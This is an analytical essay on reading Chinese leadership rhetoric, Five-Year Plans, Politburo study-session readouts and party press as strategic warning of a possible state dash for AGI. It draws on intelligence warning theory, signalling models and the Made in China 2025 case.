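# Reading leadership rhetoric and party doctrine on AI as strategic warning

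## What is strategic warning, and why look for it in speeches?

Strategic warning is notice, given early enough to act on, that a rival has decided on or is preparing a major move. The term comes from military intelligence, where the feared move was usually an attack. American officials and outside specialists now apply the idea to artificial intelligence. They want to know early if China decides to put the rapid pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) ahead of its other priorities. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. They cannot attend the meetings where China's leaders would make that decision, so they read the speeches, plans and party press articles that the leaders publish.

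Much of the vocabulary comes from Cynthia Grabo, a US government intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 who specialised in warning for most of that time. In *Anticipating Surprise*, a shortened version of a classified textbook she wrote in the early 1970s, Grabo (2002) conceded that strategic warning has no single accepted definition. Practitioners generally mean the earliest warning the warning system can give, sometimes weeks or months ahead. Tactical warning comes when the attacking forces are already in motion. An analyst can give strategic warning that an attack is probable without knowing whether it will come next week or next year.

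A warning also needs someone to receive it. For Grabo, it does not exist until the policymaker knows he has been warned, and Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the National Intelligence University, likewise describes warning as something intelligence services communicate to get a response. Applying the idea to technology as well as attacks is more recent. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper, Maria Langan-Riekhof and Herb Lin argue that governments need strategic warning of new technologies because it may be too late to shape their use after release. They are concerned with what a technology will do. Watching China for a dash to AGI is closer to Grabo's problem, because analysts must detect a decision that a few people make in private.

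### Indicators, misses and false alarms

An indicator is an observable event that is more likely if the rival has made the feared decision than if it has not. Around 1948 American agencies began listing steps the Soviet Union might take before a war, so that analysts would know what to look for. Grabo used "indicator" for a step on the list and "indication" for news that someone had taken it. Almost anything could be an indication, including a call-up of reservists, a diplomatic note, a propaganda broadcast, or the absence of something expected. *Watchman for All Seasons*, an essay on the CIA's website, describes the analyst's daily work of matching incoming scraps of information against the list and going back to old items that everyone else has stopped reading.

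*Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) counts 52 mentions of AI in the Five-Year Plan that China released in March 2026, about five times as many as in the previous plan. A leadership bent on AGI might well produce such a plan, but so might one that wanted AI in every factory and hospital, which is roughly how VandeHei reads it. The count shows that AI matters more to Beijing than it did, but it is a weak indicator of a race to AGI because either aim could explain it.

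An invented example shows how much a moderately informative indicator should change an analyst's estimate. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Beijing has ordered a dash for AGI. Suppose also that a certain new phrase would appear in a leader's speech 60 percent of the time if Beijing had given the order, and 20 percent of the time if it had not. In 100 such cases, Beijing would have given the order in ten, and the phrase would appear in six of those. The phrase would also appear in 18 of the 90 cases without an order. Beijing would therefore have given the order in six of the 24 cases where the phrase appears, so hearing it should raise her estimate from 10 percent to 25 percent.

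A miss is a feared move that arrives without warning, and a false alarm is a warning when no move is coming. If the analyst warns every time she hears the phrase, she misses four of the ten real decisions and raises eighteen false alarms. If she waits for a second event of the same strength, false alarms fall to between three and four and her warnings are right half the time, but she misses more than six of the ten. This assumes that the second event is independent of the first, which is a bad assumption about a state press, where forty newspapers repeating one phrase from Xi Jinping, China's leader, count as one event.

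Analysts have both missed real threats and raised false alarms. The United States failed to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* quotes an official post-mortem on the 1973 war that called the American analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". The United States made the opposite error in the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when it considerably overestimated the Soviet missile force. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm afterwards, because acting on it may prevent the attack. Grabo points out that Moscow was right to expect an American attack on its missile bases in Cuba in 1962. It removed the missiles because it thought an attack likely, and so no attack came.

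Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that better organisation could not get rid of these errors, because the evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow each disaster lose their effect over time. He attributed the major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and only secondarily to analysts who overlook data. The usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis or an appointed devil's advocate, are either impractical for busy leaders or create new problems. For example, as the arithmetic above shows, an agency that always assumes the worst will have fewer misses but many more false alarms.

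Korea in 1950 fits Betts's account closely. On 3 October Chinese officials summoned the Indian ambassador in Beijing and told him that China would enter the war if American and UN forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line between North and South Korea. When President Truman and General MacArthur met on Wake Island on 15 October, both thought Chinese intervention unlikely. Chinese forces were first detected in Korea around 26 October. In early November Chinese propaganda swung to all-out support for North Korea, and on 15 November the responsible committee in Washington gave what Grabo considers substantial warning of a major intervention. Nobody halted the American and UN advance, and the Chinese launched their main offensive on 26 November.

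In Korea, analysts issued a warning and commanders did not act on it. Grabo counts this as a failure of the whole warning effort. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues for grading such cases on a spectrum from full success to complete failure, and Korea belongs somewhere in the middle.

Grabo also concluded that the most accurate judgement in a crisis has often come from a minority inside each agency. But her cases are mostly crises that did happen, so the people who expected trouble were bound to look good. Minorities who predicted attacks that never came are less likely to be recorded. Her advice to give the experienced minority a hearing still holds, but a warning of a Chinese dash for AGI isn't more credible because few people share it.

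### Capability and intention

An old military rule holds that intelligence officers should estimate a rival's capabilities, or what it can do, but not its intentions, or what it means to do. Grabo traced the rule to the needs of field commanders, who must prepare for whatever the enemy in front of them can do. She thought the rule sound for them, and blamed the near-disaster in Korea on commanders who ignored it and did not prepare for a Chinese attack because they presumed that China did not intend one.

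She did not think a government could follow the rule. Presidents and legislators want to know what a rival is going to do, and they judge intelligence agencies by the answer. Capabilities are also harder to measure than the rule implies. Chinese deployments to Manchuria before the November offensive were probably at least double most estimates at the time. In Vietnam, the enemy's intentions were sometimes easier to know than his means. Analysts had little doubt that the North meant to supply its units in the South through Laos, but they had great trouble working out how much was getting through.

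She considered capability the best evidence of intention. States do not ordinarily pay for a great build-up of force without expecting to use it, so a sudden and expensive one is often the most valid single sign of what a state intends. She asked people who doubted this to imagine the German high command in spring 1944, looking across the Channel at the Allied armies in Britain and wondering whether anyone could judge the Allies' intent.

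This carries over badly to AI. An armoured division at a border has few everyday uses, but the same AI chips can train a would-be AGI one month and answer shoppers' questions the next. We would expect a Chinese computing build-up in a race to AGI, but also in an ordinary commercial boom. Grabo's best indicator is therefore much less useful here, and the analyst has to rely more on political indicators, which she regarded as ambiguous. She would still insist on assessing capability first, because a government without the chips cannot win a race, whatever its leader announces.

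Strategic warning is unlikely to come as a single sign that everyone accepts. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, recounts a meeting at which military planners all agreed that an unmistakable indicator would precede war. Each officer then described his own indicator, and the others rejected it. After more than ninety minutes, they were further apart than when they started. People have studied war for much longer than AGI, so agreeing on indicators for AGI is probably harder.

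### What a decision to race would look like

Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which leaves open who decides what counts as "most". For warning, the exact threshold matters less than whether a government has made something like AGI its goal.

A crash programme is a state effort that concentrates money, people and equipment on one goal ahead of competing priorities. The American project to build the atomic bomb is the standard example, and in 2024 a US congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. A government can spend heavily on AI, praise it weekly and subsidise it in every province without having a crash programme, if it doesn't put AI ahead of its other priorities.

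China would be starting from behind. In late November 2026, the best public American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models lagged by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, and never by less than four. The size of the gap depends on the measure. This autumn Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of only 3 percent on a single benchmark, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

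A decision to close that gap might show in words first, mostly because leaders have to issue instructions before ministries find the money, builders put up data centres and fill them with chips, and anyone trains a model. An instruction takes a day to issue, while a large data centre takes a year or more to build and a chip plant takes several. In a country as big as China, the instruction also has to reach many people, including provincial officials, university presidents, bank managers and the heads of private firms, and the party uses published texts to reach them. Those texts are dated and easy to keep, so an analyst can compare this year's wording with last year's, which is the kind of patient research Grabo thought warning depended on.

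The Korean case gives some support. China sent its message to the Indian ambassador more than three weeks before Chinese troops were first detected in Korea, and nearly eight weeks before the main offensive. But Beijing sent that message because it wanted Washington to stop, whereas a government starting a crash programme might prefer that nobody noticed. The Manhattan Project was kept secret even from most of Congress. Reading official texts should therefore work better for detecting a broad mobilisation, which needs thousands of willing people, than a closed project in a few laboratories, which may leave no trace in the newspapers.

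### Who speaks, and in what kind of sentence

In China the Communist Party stands above the government. The Politburo, which has about two dozen members and a smaller Standing Committee, sets the party's line under Xi Jinping, the general secretary. The State Council, the government's cabinet, is led by the premier and turns that line into plans and regulations. Below it, several ministries share responsibility for AI, chiefly the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles planning and large investments, and the ministries for industry and for science. The provinces have their own governments and budgets, and in each the party secretary outranks the governor. Provincial leaders also have good reason to appear keen on whatever Beijing has just praised. A document's significance depends on its issuer as well as its type. A Politburo text binds everyone below it, while a city's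 plan for AGI may reveal little beyond that city's ambitions.

A sentence of official text, whoever issues it, can be propaganda, aspiration or commitment. The examples here are invented. Propaganda is meant to impress an audience and requires no one to act differently, as in "Chinese artificial intelligence brings light to the peoples of the world." An aspiration states a wish, such as "China will strive to stand at the forefront of general AI by 2035." Officials may take guidance from it, but it includes no budget and no penalty for anyone if the goal is missed. A commitment binds money, offices or careers, as in "From January the Ministry of Finance will pay 60 billion yuan to three AGI laboratories, whose directors will answer for the results in their yearly assessments." An outsider can later check whether the ministry paid the money and whether any director lost a job.

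Real sentences are harder to classify than these. A commitment may relabel money that a ministry had already promised, and an aspiration may become a commitment a year later, when someone budgets for it.

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, which studies AI governance, argues that Americans regularly mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and that the error usually comes from central policy documents. For example, Beijing treats data as a strategic national asset, and American commentators infer that Chinese laboratories have an advantage in it. Yet the Chinese industry that prepares specialised data for the later stages of training is, by her account, at a very early stage compared with the American one. The benchmark gap supports her argument about capability, but that argument does not settle what Beijing intends, because a government that had just decided to catch up would also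 publish ambitions it had not yet met.

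## When do a government's words reveal its intentions?

A government may publish ambitions because it has decided to catch up or only because it wants to look ambitious. Economists, and later scholars of international relations, developed theories of how an outsider might tell the difference. Most of these theories treat words as good evidence when a speaker who did not mean them would lose too much by saying them. Much of the difficulty with Chinese texts is working out who stands to lose what.

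### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no direct penalty for the speaker, whether or not it is true. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender makes a statement, and the receiver responds with an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that the statement can convey some information even though the sender can lie freely, but only coarsely. The sender divides the range of possible facts into bands and reports which band the truth lies in. The report can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

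Suppose a government's priority for AI lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and the government wants a foreign analyst to think the figure is 10 points higher than it really is. She can't trust an exact figure, because a government at 37 would claim 47 if it expected her to believe it. She can trust a report of only "below 30" or "above 30". Her best guess is 15 after the first and 65 after the second. A government at exactly 30 wants her to guess 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so it has no preference. Governments below 30 prefer the low report and those above 30 prefer the high one, so both report truthfully. If the government wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, no dividing line works and she learns nothing from its report.

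Rival states usually have very different interests, so an American reader should expect to learn very little from a Chinese speech addressed to foreigners. Chinese officials' interests are closer to those of their leaders, so a text written for them may be more informative. This is one reason to prefer a notice to provincial governments over a speech at an international conference.

### Paying now and paying later

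Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a message costly. A leader can sink costs by spending money up front that the state cannot get back, as when it mobilises troops. Leaders can also tie their hands by ensuring that they will face a penalty if they back down later, usually by making a public promise that people at home will punish them for breaking. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

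Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argued that mobilisation costs a state money whatever happens and also improves its chances if war comes. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible. A large build-up of computing power similarly costs money immediately and leaves a government better placed to race later, so a government might buy the chips before deciding whether to race.

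Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, borrowing from Erving Goffman, a sociologist who studied how people manage the impressions they make. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, an account of his work, Jervis contrasted signals, which a state can send with little effort or sacrifice, with indices, which are hard to fake because they demand too much of the actor or are too integral to it. A promise to build an AGI laboratory is a signal, while moving the best engineers out of a missile programme to staff it would be closer to an index. Indices can also become unreliable, because a government that knows what foreigners are watching has a reason to stage it.

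### Two governments and one announcement

Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to announce that they are pursuing AGI. The first is running a crash programme to build it. The second follows ordinary industrial policy, in which AI is one of several favoured industries. Announcing is worth 5 to the first, which has thousands of people to recruit and direct, and 3 to the second, which wants prestige and investors. Silence is worth 0 to both, and each government announces only if doing so is worth more to it than silence.

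| What the announcement costs | Crash programme | Ordinary policy | Who announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | Both |
| 4, whoever makes it | 5 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | Crash programme only |
| 6, because it alerts rivals, for the crash programme only | 5 − 6 = −1 | 3 | Ordinary policy only |

When the announcement is free, an analyst learns nothing from it, because either government would make it. When it costs 4, only the racing government would make it. In the third case, only the government that is not racing would talk about AGI, so she should worry about the quiet one. This could happen if rivals responded to the announcement by cutting off advanced chips. A crash programme would need those chips badly, while a government that mostly wanted AI in its factories could manage with older ones.

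The results depend on the numbers. If making the announcement imposes a loss between 3 and 5, only the government with a real programme makes it. Both make it if the loss is lower, and neither does if it is higher. The example also assumes that the announcement is worth more to the government with a real programme. A government with little else to show may value an AGI slogan just as highly, and then no loss that falls equally on both can distinguish them.

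Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that the danger of alarming a rival can make words more informative. A state that threatens another risks damaging their relationship on matters unrelated to the threat. A state that cares little about the issue won't take that risk, so a threat is informative even when making it carries no direct penalty. The third row is the reverse case. Trager's state wants its rival to know how determined it is, because it hopes the rival will give way, whereas a government with a crash programme may only want its rivals not to notice.

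### Who punishes empty words in an autocracy?

Xi Jinping faces no election, so it isn't obvious that a public promise could bind him. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, by Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe, tests whether Chinese citizens mind empty words, using two survey experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. One gave respondents a hypothetical crisis, and the other selectively reminded them of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had first made an explicit threat to use force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing.

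A larger set of experiments supports the first result. Li and Chen (2018) surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults and found that empty threats and broken commitments led to substantial disapproval of the government, mainly because respondents feared for China's international reputation. Both studies measured opinion rather than punishment, although Li and Chen also describe several ways citizens can express disapproval. Both also concern foreign policy commitments, where a failure to act is easy to see, whereas few citizens would notice if the government quietly fell behind on a goal for general AI.

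For AI, the distinction between threats and bluster matters more than whether audience costs exist. A leader could be embarrassed by failing to meet a specific prediction such as "We will have AGI by 2030," but not by a vague aspiration, which may win some applause. Analysts should therefore give extra weight to dates and numbers.

Chinese leaders can also say little and still make it harder for themselves to back down. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that allowing an anti-foreign protest is informative because protests are risky for the regime and damaging to repress. But foreigners may not read such a signal as intended. In a 2022 survey experiment in 11 countries, the Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* found that many respondents lowered their estimate of Beijing's willingness to use force after it publicised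 a crisis.

### Speech as an instruction

The better argument that insincere official statements have consequences for the Chinese government rests mainly on how officials respond to them, rather than on public opinion. The party's published texts also instruct officials, whose careers depend on being seen to comply. If the government announced an AGI goal without meaning it, provinces would soon be building AGI parks, universities opening AGI institutes and banks lending to both.

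A government with a crash programme speaks in order to get that response, while a government with an ordinary policy would find the response wasteful. If the waste lowers only the second government's payoff, by 4, that government ends up at −1 and stays quiet. The first keeps its full 5, so speaking would be good evidence of a crash programme.

Made in China 2025 shows how far officials respond to a central plan. The State Council issued the ten-year plan in 2015 to make China a leader in ten advanced manufacturing sectors. In November 2016 Beijing set up a special fund for the plan and told local governments to support related projects, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing no longer requires local governments to work on ‘Made in China 2025’*. In 2017 and early 2018 it published lists of local governments that had done outstanding work. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*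 (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a Rhodium Group study for the US Chamber of Commerce, counts 445 national policy documents by the end of 2018 and describes "profound waste" as local governments launched duplicate projects.

This case also shows two weaknesses in the argument. Beijing tolerated the waste for years, so the prospect of waste may not deter an insincere government from making such statements. Officials also complied unevenly. Average government grants to listed companies rose by 80 percent between 2015 and 2023, but firms outside the ten sectors gained at least as much as firms inside them, so officials may have used the slogan to fund what they already wanted.

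Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models speakers who can lie but are penalized for it. Nearly all of them exaggerate. A listener can correct for this over most of the range by discounting every claim, but at the top many speakers use the strongest available phrase, so it doesn't distinguish the committed from the merely keen. Chinese official prose has many phrases near the top of its range.

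### Propaganda as a show of strength

Much of what the party publishes may be meant to display its power rather than to persuade anyone. Haifeng Huang's *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) argues that authoritarian governments often use propaganda to show that they are strong enough to impose it. In Huang's study of Chinese college students who had to take political education courses, those with more exposure to the material were no more satisfied with the system of government, but they were more likely to think the regime strong and less willing to join in dissent. A 2015 blog post on the paper compares this with Trajan's Column in Rome, which impresses people by its size even though nobody on the ground can make out the carvings above the first two spirals.

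The students' exposure was not random, so Huang followed with an experiment in April 2016, reported in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*. He recruited 598 people from a Chinese crowdsourcing site. Three groups each saw one piece of real propaganda: an extravagant poem about Xi by a news agency editor, an editorial attacking an outspoken property tycoon, or a report that 95 percent of overseas viewers had enjoyed a widely mocked television gala. A fourth group saw nothing. Huang then asked all four groups what they thought of the country and the government, and how willing they were to join a "collective walk", a well-understood code for a protest.

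Compared with the fourth group, people who saw propaganda scored 0.19 lower on an index of attitudes that summed five items, each ranging from 0 to 1. Their willingness to protest was 0.07 lower on a similar scale. The poem lowered attitude scores the most, by 0.31, while Huang could not reliably detect any drop from the gala report. The participants were younger and better educated than the general population, and the study measured protest only by what they said they would do.

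Some propaganda does persuade. In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, Fisman and colleagues showed participants in China short videos about proposed amendments to a law, then invited them to send the government their opinions. Nationalist videos reduced opposing feedback by 4.8 percentage points. These were popular clips already circulating online, very different from slogans on banners.

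To a foreign analyst, a large number of articles praising Chinese AI mostly shows that the party can produce them in bulk and wants people at home to see them. A government could do this whether or not it had a crash AI programme.

### Silence and concealment

Silence is easiest to interpret when listeners can check a speaker's claims, so the speaker can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s. Suppose several sellers can each prove how good their product is. The seller with the best product does so. Buyers then assume that the silent sellers' products are worse than average, which gives the next best seller a reason to speak. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by speaking, so buyers can infer that a seller who stays silent has the worst product.

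An analyst can't infer from a government's silence that it has a secret AGI programme. A government without one would gladly prove it, but showing inspectors ten ordinary laboratories does not rule out an eleventh. Because it can't prove that it has no programme, its silence looks the same as that of a government with one. An analyst may learn more from a government that was talking and then stopped.

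Between 2015 and 2017 Xinhua, the state news agency, and *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, ran over 1,400 articles that mentioned Made in China 2025. Eliot Chen, who counted them for *“Made in China 2025” Unmade?*, a study for the think tank MacroPolo, found just 17 in five American news outlets from 2014 to 2017. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative published a report on Chinese trade practices that mentioned the plan 116 times. In April the Trump administration announced tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, and trade talks in early May ended without a deal. Coverage in the two Chinese outlets all but stopped on 17 May, by Chen's count, with about 40 articles over the following year.

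In June, Reuters reported in *Facing US blowback, Beijing softens ‘Made in China 2025’ message*, carried by Free Malaysia Today, that Xinhua had used the term more than 140 times in Chinese in the first five months of the year but not once since 5 June. Three state media journalists said they had been told not to use it, while two others had received no such instructions. Chinese officials were meanwhile telling foreigners that the most controversial parts of the plan were only proposals by academics. A Western diplomat told Reuters, "They won't stop doing it. The way they talk about it is changing."

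The name then disappeared from government documents too. A new guideline to local authorities omitted it in December 2018. The premier's annual work report also omitted it the following March, the Macau Daily Times reported, though the previous year's report had featured it prominently. Trump cited the silence as evidence that China had abandoned the plan, according to PBS's *Made in China 2025*.

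### How much of the programme continued

The December 2018 guideline kept preferential treatment for companies seeking special funds for "industrial transformation and upgrading". The government's advisers reissued the plan's technical roadmap, with its targets for each sector, in 2019 and 2023, as Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025) note in *Made in China 2025*, a staff paper for a US congressional commission. Tax benefits for innovation grew by an average of 28.8 percent a year between 2018 and 2022, according to Boullenois and colleagues. The Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China’s Industrial Policies*, in its June 2026 version, adds that nearly 1,800 government investment funds tied to the plan had raised $627 billion by 2020, about 42 percent of their target. It also judges that the Five-Year Plan adopted this year deepens the effort in sectors where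 China still lags.

Some of this might have happened without the programme. Tax relief on research benefits many kinds of firms, and China was already on course to dominate shipbuilding and electrical equipment before 2015. The Rhodium study's sponsor also represents American companies that compete with Chinese ones. But the money kept growing after China dropped the programme's name, and nobody has identified a major part of the programme that ended in 2018.

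Results are a poorer guide to whether Beijing meant what it said. Blaugher and colleagues judge that China broadly met its targets in about half the sectors. The European Chamber of Commerce in China is harsher, finding clear technological leadership only in shipbuilding, high-speed rail and electric cars, NBC Connecticut reported. Chips fell furthest short. The roadmap foresaw local firms supplying half of domestic demand by 2020, but they supplied 16.6 percent. Yet Beijing was trying very hard to hit that target, and state-led investment in chips had passed $150 billion by 2024.

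### Reading a term that disappears

Two major outlets had used the name for years and dropped it within weeks. That was no accident, so the leadership evidently cared about American pressure. Chen calls the move a "concession in perception". He also notes that it came in the same week that Trump offered a reprieve to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that Washington had cut off from American parts, though he can't establish that there was a bargain. But the silence was not diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence much more likely under one explanation than under its rivals, of whether China had given up the industrial aim, which mattered most to Washington. China would have stopped naming the plan if it had dropped it, but also if it had only grown tired of being attacked for it.

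Related phrases were a better guide to the government's intentions. Chen found that mentions of "indigenous innovation" held steady after May 2018 and that "core technology" became somewhat more common. Xi did not use the name in a speech on innovation on 28 May, eleven days after it vanished from the press, but he told his audience that key technology "cannot be demanded, bought or begged". If the government had dropped the aim as well as the name, we would expect this vocabulary to have faded too.

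The episode probably changed how Chinese leaders write. The 2018 tariffs followed from a published document, and would have followed whether or not Beijing meant every target in it. In the worked example, alerting rivals now lowers either government's payoff by 6. Announcing would leave the government with a crash programme at −1 and the one with an ordinary policy at −3, so neither announces. The absence of an AGI target from a Chinese plan written in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that China has no such goal than it would have been in 2015.

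But Beijing hid very little in this case. It stopped using a name but left the roadmaps, tax rules and investment funds where foreign researchers could find them. A programme that was secret from the start would leave much less evidence. If the Chinese phrase for general AI vanished from official speeches next spring, an analyst should first check what American officials had been saying about general AI in the preceding months, and then whether the ministries had stopped funding it.

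## How are Chinese party texts made and read?

An analyst may need to check Xi's speeches to learn whether a phrase has vanished, and notices on provincial finance bureaus' websites to learn whether a ministry has stopped funding the policy behind it.

### From the Central Committee to the provinces

Party and government papers circulate in three systems: classified, internal and public. Foreigners know little about the classified one. *Valedictory*, Alice Miller's 2018 essay on methods she had used inside and outside the US government, compares the other two. The party limits who may read internal publications and lets officials and experts argue in them. It controls the content of public ones, which anyone may read, and uses them to announce what the leaders have settled on. Foreign readers mostly see only the public publications.

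In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the think tank RAND, Howard Wang (2025) describes how the party produces a major document. Leaders appoint a drafting team and give it directions. The team researches and writes a draft, other leaders and interested offices suggest changes, and a senior body, usually the Politburo, approves the result. The report to the party congress, which meets every five years, receives several thousand suggested changes over about a year. Party media say that a 2013 decision on economic reform took 200 days and went back to Xi repeatedly. A sentence in such a document counts for more than a minister's remark because many offices have had a chance to object to it.

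That decision came from the Central Committee, a body of about 200 senior officials that formally outranks the Politburo but has less power in practice. The table lists the main public texts.

| Text | Who writes and approves it | What it usually fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decision | Drafting team under the Politburo; the Central Committee adopts it | The party's line for years, sometimes with an end date; no budget |
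| Politburo meeting readout | Central party staff; Xinhua publishes it | Priorities for the coming months; rarely a date or a responsible office |
| Study session readout | Central party staff; Xinhua publishes it | Themes and priorities; no deadline or budget |
| Five-Year Plan outline | State planners, following party recommendations; the legislature approves it | Numerical targets and named projects |
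| Government Work Report | The premier's staff; the legislature approves it each March | Targets for the year; the finance ministry presents the budget separately |
| State Council opinion | A lead ministry; the State Council approves it | Tasks and goals, often with dates and responsible ministries |
| Ministry notice | One or more ministries | Application deadlines, rules on who qualifies, sometimes sums of money |
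| Provincial measures | Provincial governments | Subsidy rates, ceilings and expiry dates |
| *People's Daily* or *Qiushi* article | Newspaper staff, a party office's writing team or a named official | Nothing directly; it explains a policy to officials |

*Qiushi* is the Central Committee's journal of theory. Apart from the *Qiushi* articles, the texts in the table run from most to least authoritative, and the lower ones tend to be more detailed. A Central Committee decision commits the whole party to a direction but provides no money, whereas a province might offer to cover a fifth of the price of new factory machines until a certain date. An analyst needs the notices and measures to tell whether anyone is acting on the decision, and she needs the decision to tell whether a province offering subsidies is following Beijing or acting on its own.

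The Five-Year Plan reaches the public in two steps. Xinhua's *China unveils top 10 trending media terms of 2025* (2025) reports that party leaders adopted recommendations for the current plan in October 2025. The legislature received the finished plan the following March. The plan separates binding targets, which officials must meet, from expected ones, which they hope the economy will deliver. Much of the rest is vaguer. Ben Murphy, a translator at Georgetown University, calls the 2026 plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics" in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. For example, the plan would give companies more scientific data from state projects but leaves open who will choose the companies.

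Ministries and the State Council have to fill such gaps. Notices go to every level of government as policy directives, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese documents. Sometimes the party and the State Council issue a text jointly, which combines the party's authority with the government's staff and money. They did this with a special action plan on household spending, which contains 30 actions by CSIS's count.

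### A study session from start to finish

Politburo study sessions grew out of law lectures that began in 1986, and they became a regular institution in December 2002. The Politburo had held 93 by July 2014. The party's General Office and Policy Research Office do most of the preparation. The General Office also runs the leaders' meetings and paperwork. Zhengzhou Evening News (2010), which spoke to lecturers, reported that a top leader may ask for a theme, or General Office staff may pick a current issue and seek approval.

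Osamu Tanaka (2007), in *党中央政治局集団学習会の内幕* ("the inside story of the Politburo study sessions"), summarised a Chinese magazine's account of how the lectures are then prepared. The ministries concerned form a group, which chooses people to write and deliver the lecture. Sometimes several groups compete, which also provides a backup if one fails. The two party offices clear the final text. The work usually takes about three months, though leaders may settle a theme half a year ahead or at short notice. Zhao Shukai, a researcher at a State Council institute, got an unexpected phone call in the summer of 2006 and gave his lecture on 30 November.

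The lecture is therefore closer to an official briefing than to a scholar's own opinion. Ministry officials also know the theme months before Xinhua reports the session, so the public report is a late signal. These accounts date from before Xi took over in 2012, and the procedure may have changed since.

According to *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021), a briefing from Singapore's East Asian Institute, a session consists of an 80-minute lecture, 30 minutes of discussion and 10 minutes of closing remarks by the leader, and Xi uses fewer scholars and more officials as lecturers than his predecessor did. Zhengzhou Evening News (2014) reported that officials spoke at five of Xi's first 15 sessions and that two had no lecturer. For one of the 15, in September 2013, the Politburo went to an exhibition in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district.

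The lecturer at a Politburo study session normally ends with "work recommendations", but Xinhua seldom reveals what they were. Its summary of a 2025 session on AI, which CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* (2025) prints in Chinese and English, gives the lecturer one sentence, says the members "listened attentively", and then sets out over several paragraphs what Xi emphasised and pointed out. Xinhua's summary of a December 2021 session on the legal system, which Nanjing Audit University's *机关党委理论学习资料* (2021) reprinted for its party members, follows the same format and also says the members listened attentively. Only the parts that change from session to session can be informative. Praise for the leader never changes, and the Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP Politburo Holds Its First Collective Study Session for 2020* (2020) describes the sessions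 as part of a campaign to present Xi as a policy expert.

The summary is also not a transcript. Xi Corpus Atlas' *Methodology*, from an online archive of Xi's texts, treats its wording as the summarisers' rather than Xi's. The party publishes the full speech from only some sessions, sometimes long afterwards. For example, Xi spoke to a session on the *Communist Manifesto* in April 2018, and *Qiushi* printed the speech in November 2019. *Methodology* warns that just before such an article appears, Xinhua often announces it in a report that looks like the speech but is another summary.

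After the session, copies of the readout circulate. Lower party committees must hold their own study meetings, and inspectors check on them. In April 2023 the party committee at the Hefei Institutes of Physical Science sent its branches a reader, *机关党支部理论学习参考* (2023), which included the latest study session readout. A reading list of this kind is a poor guide to importance. For example, Beijing Normal University's *理论学习周报* (2026) for 7 September put Xi's letter congratulating a children's radio programme on its seventieth anniversary first, ahead of his speech at a summit.

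Ministries and provinces then hold meetings on the theme, and some issue notices that include dates or sums of money. An analyst should check whether the policy predates the session. The Center for Strategic Translation notes that leaders choose themes to signal priorities to officials across the country, and they can do that long after setting the policy. The first session on AI came in October 2018, fifteen months after the State Council published its national AI plan.

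### Why the wording is fixed

A fixed formulation (*tifa*, 提法) is an approved phrase that officials must repeat exactly. In Wang's view, Michael Schoenhals's *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992) did the most to shape how foreigners study these phrases. Schoenhals argued that by prescribing some wordings and forbidding others, party leaders control what people say and, through that, some of what they do.

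Party leaders sometimes control wording down to the individual phrase. In April 1953 the Central Committee told every party committee, ministry and newspaper to replace the slogan "technology leans to one side" with "learn from the advanced science and technology of the Soviet Union". Both slogans promoted Soviet methods to engineers, so the leaders must have cared about the phrasing itself. In 1986 a group planning political reform spent two days choosing a phrase to sum up what it had already agreed.

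Once leaders announce a formulation, officials show their loyalty by repeating it, a practice called *biaotai* (表态). One local official told the sociologist Xueguang Zhou that a report to superiors that omits the projects assigned from above is not a good one, however much work it describes. Officials therefore give up almost nothing by repeating a formulation, and party leaders complain that the repetition is often insincere.

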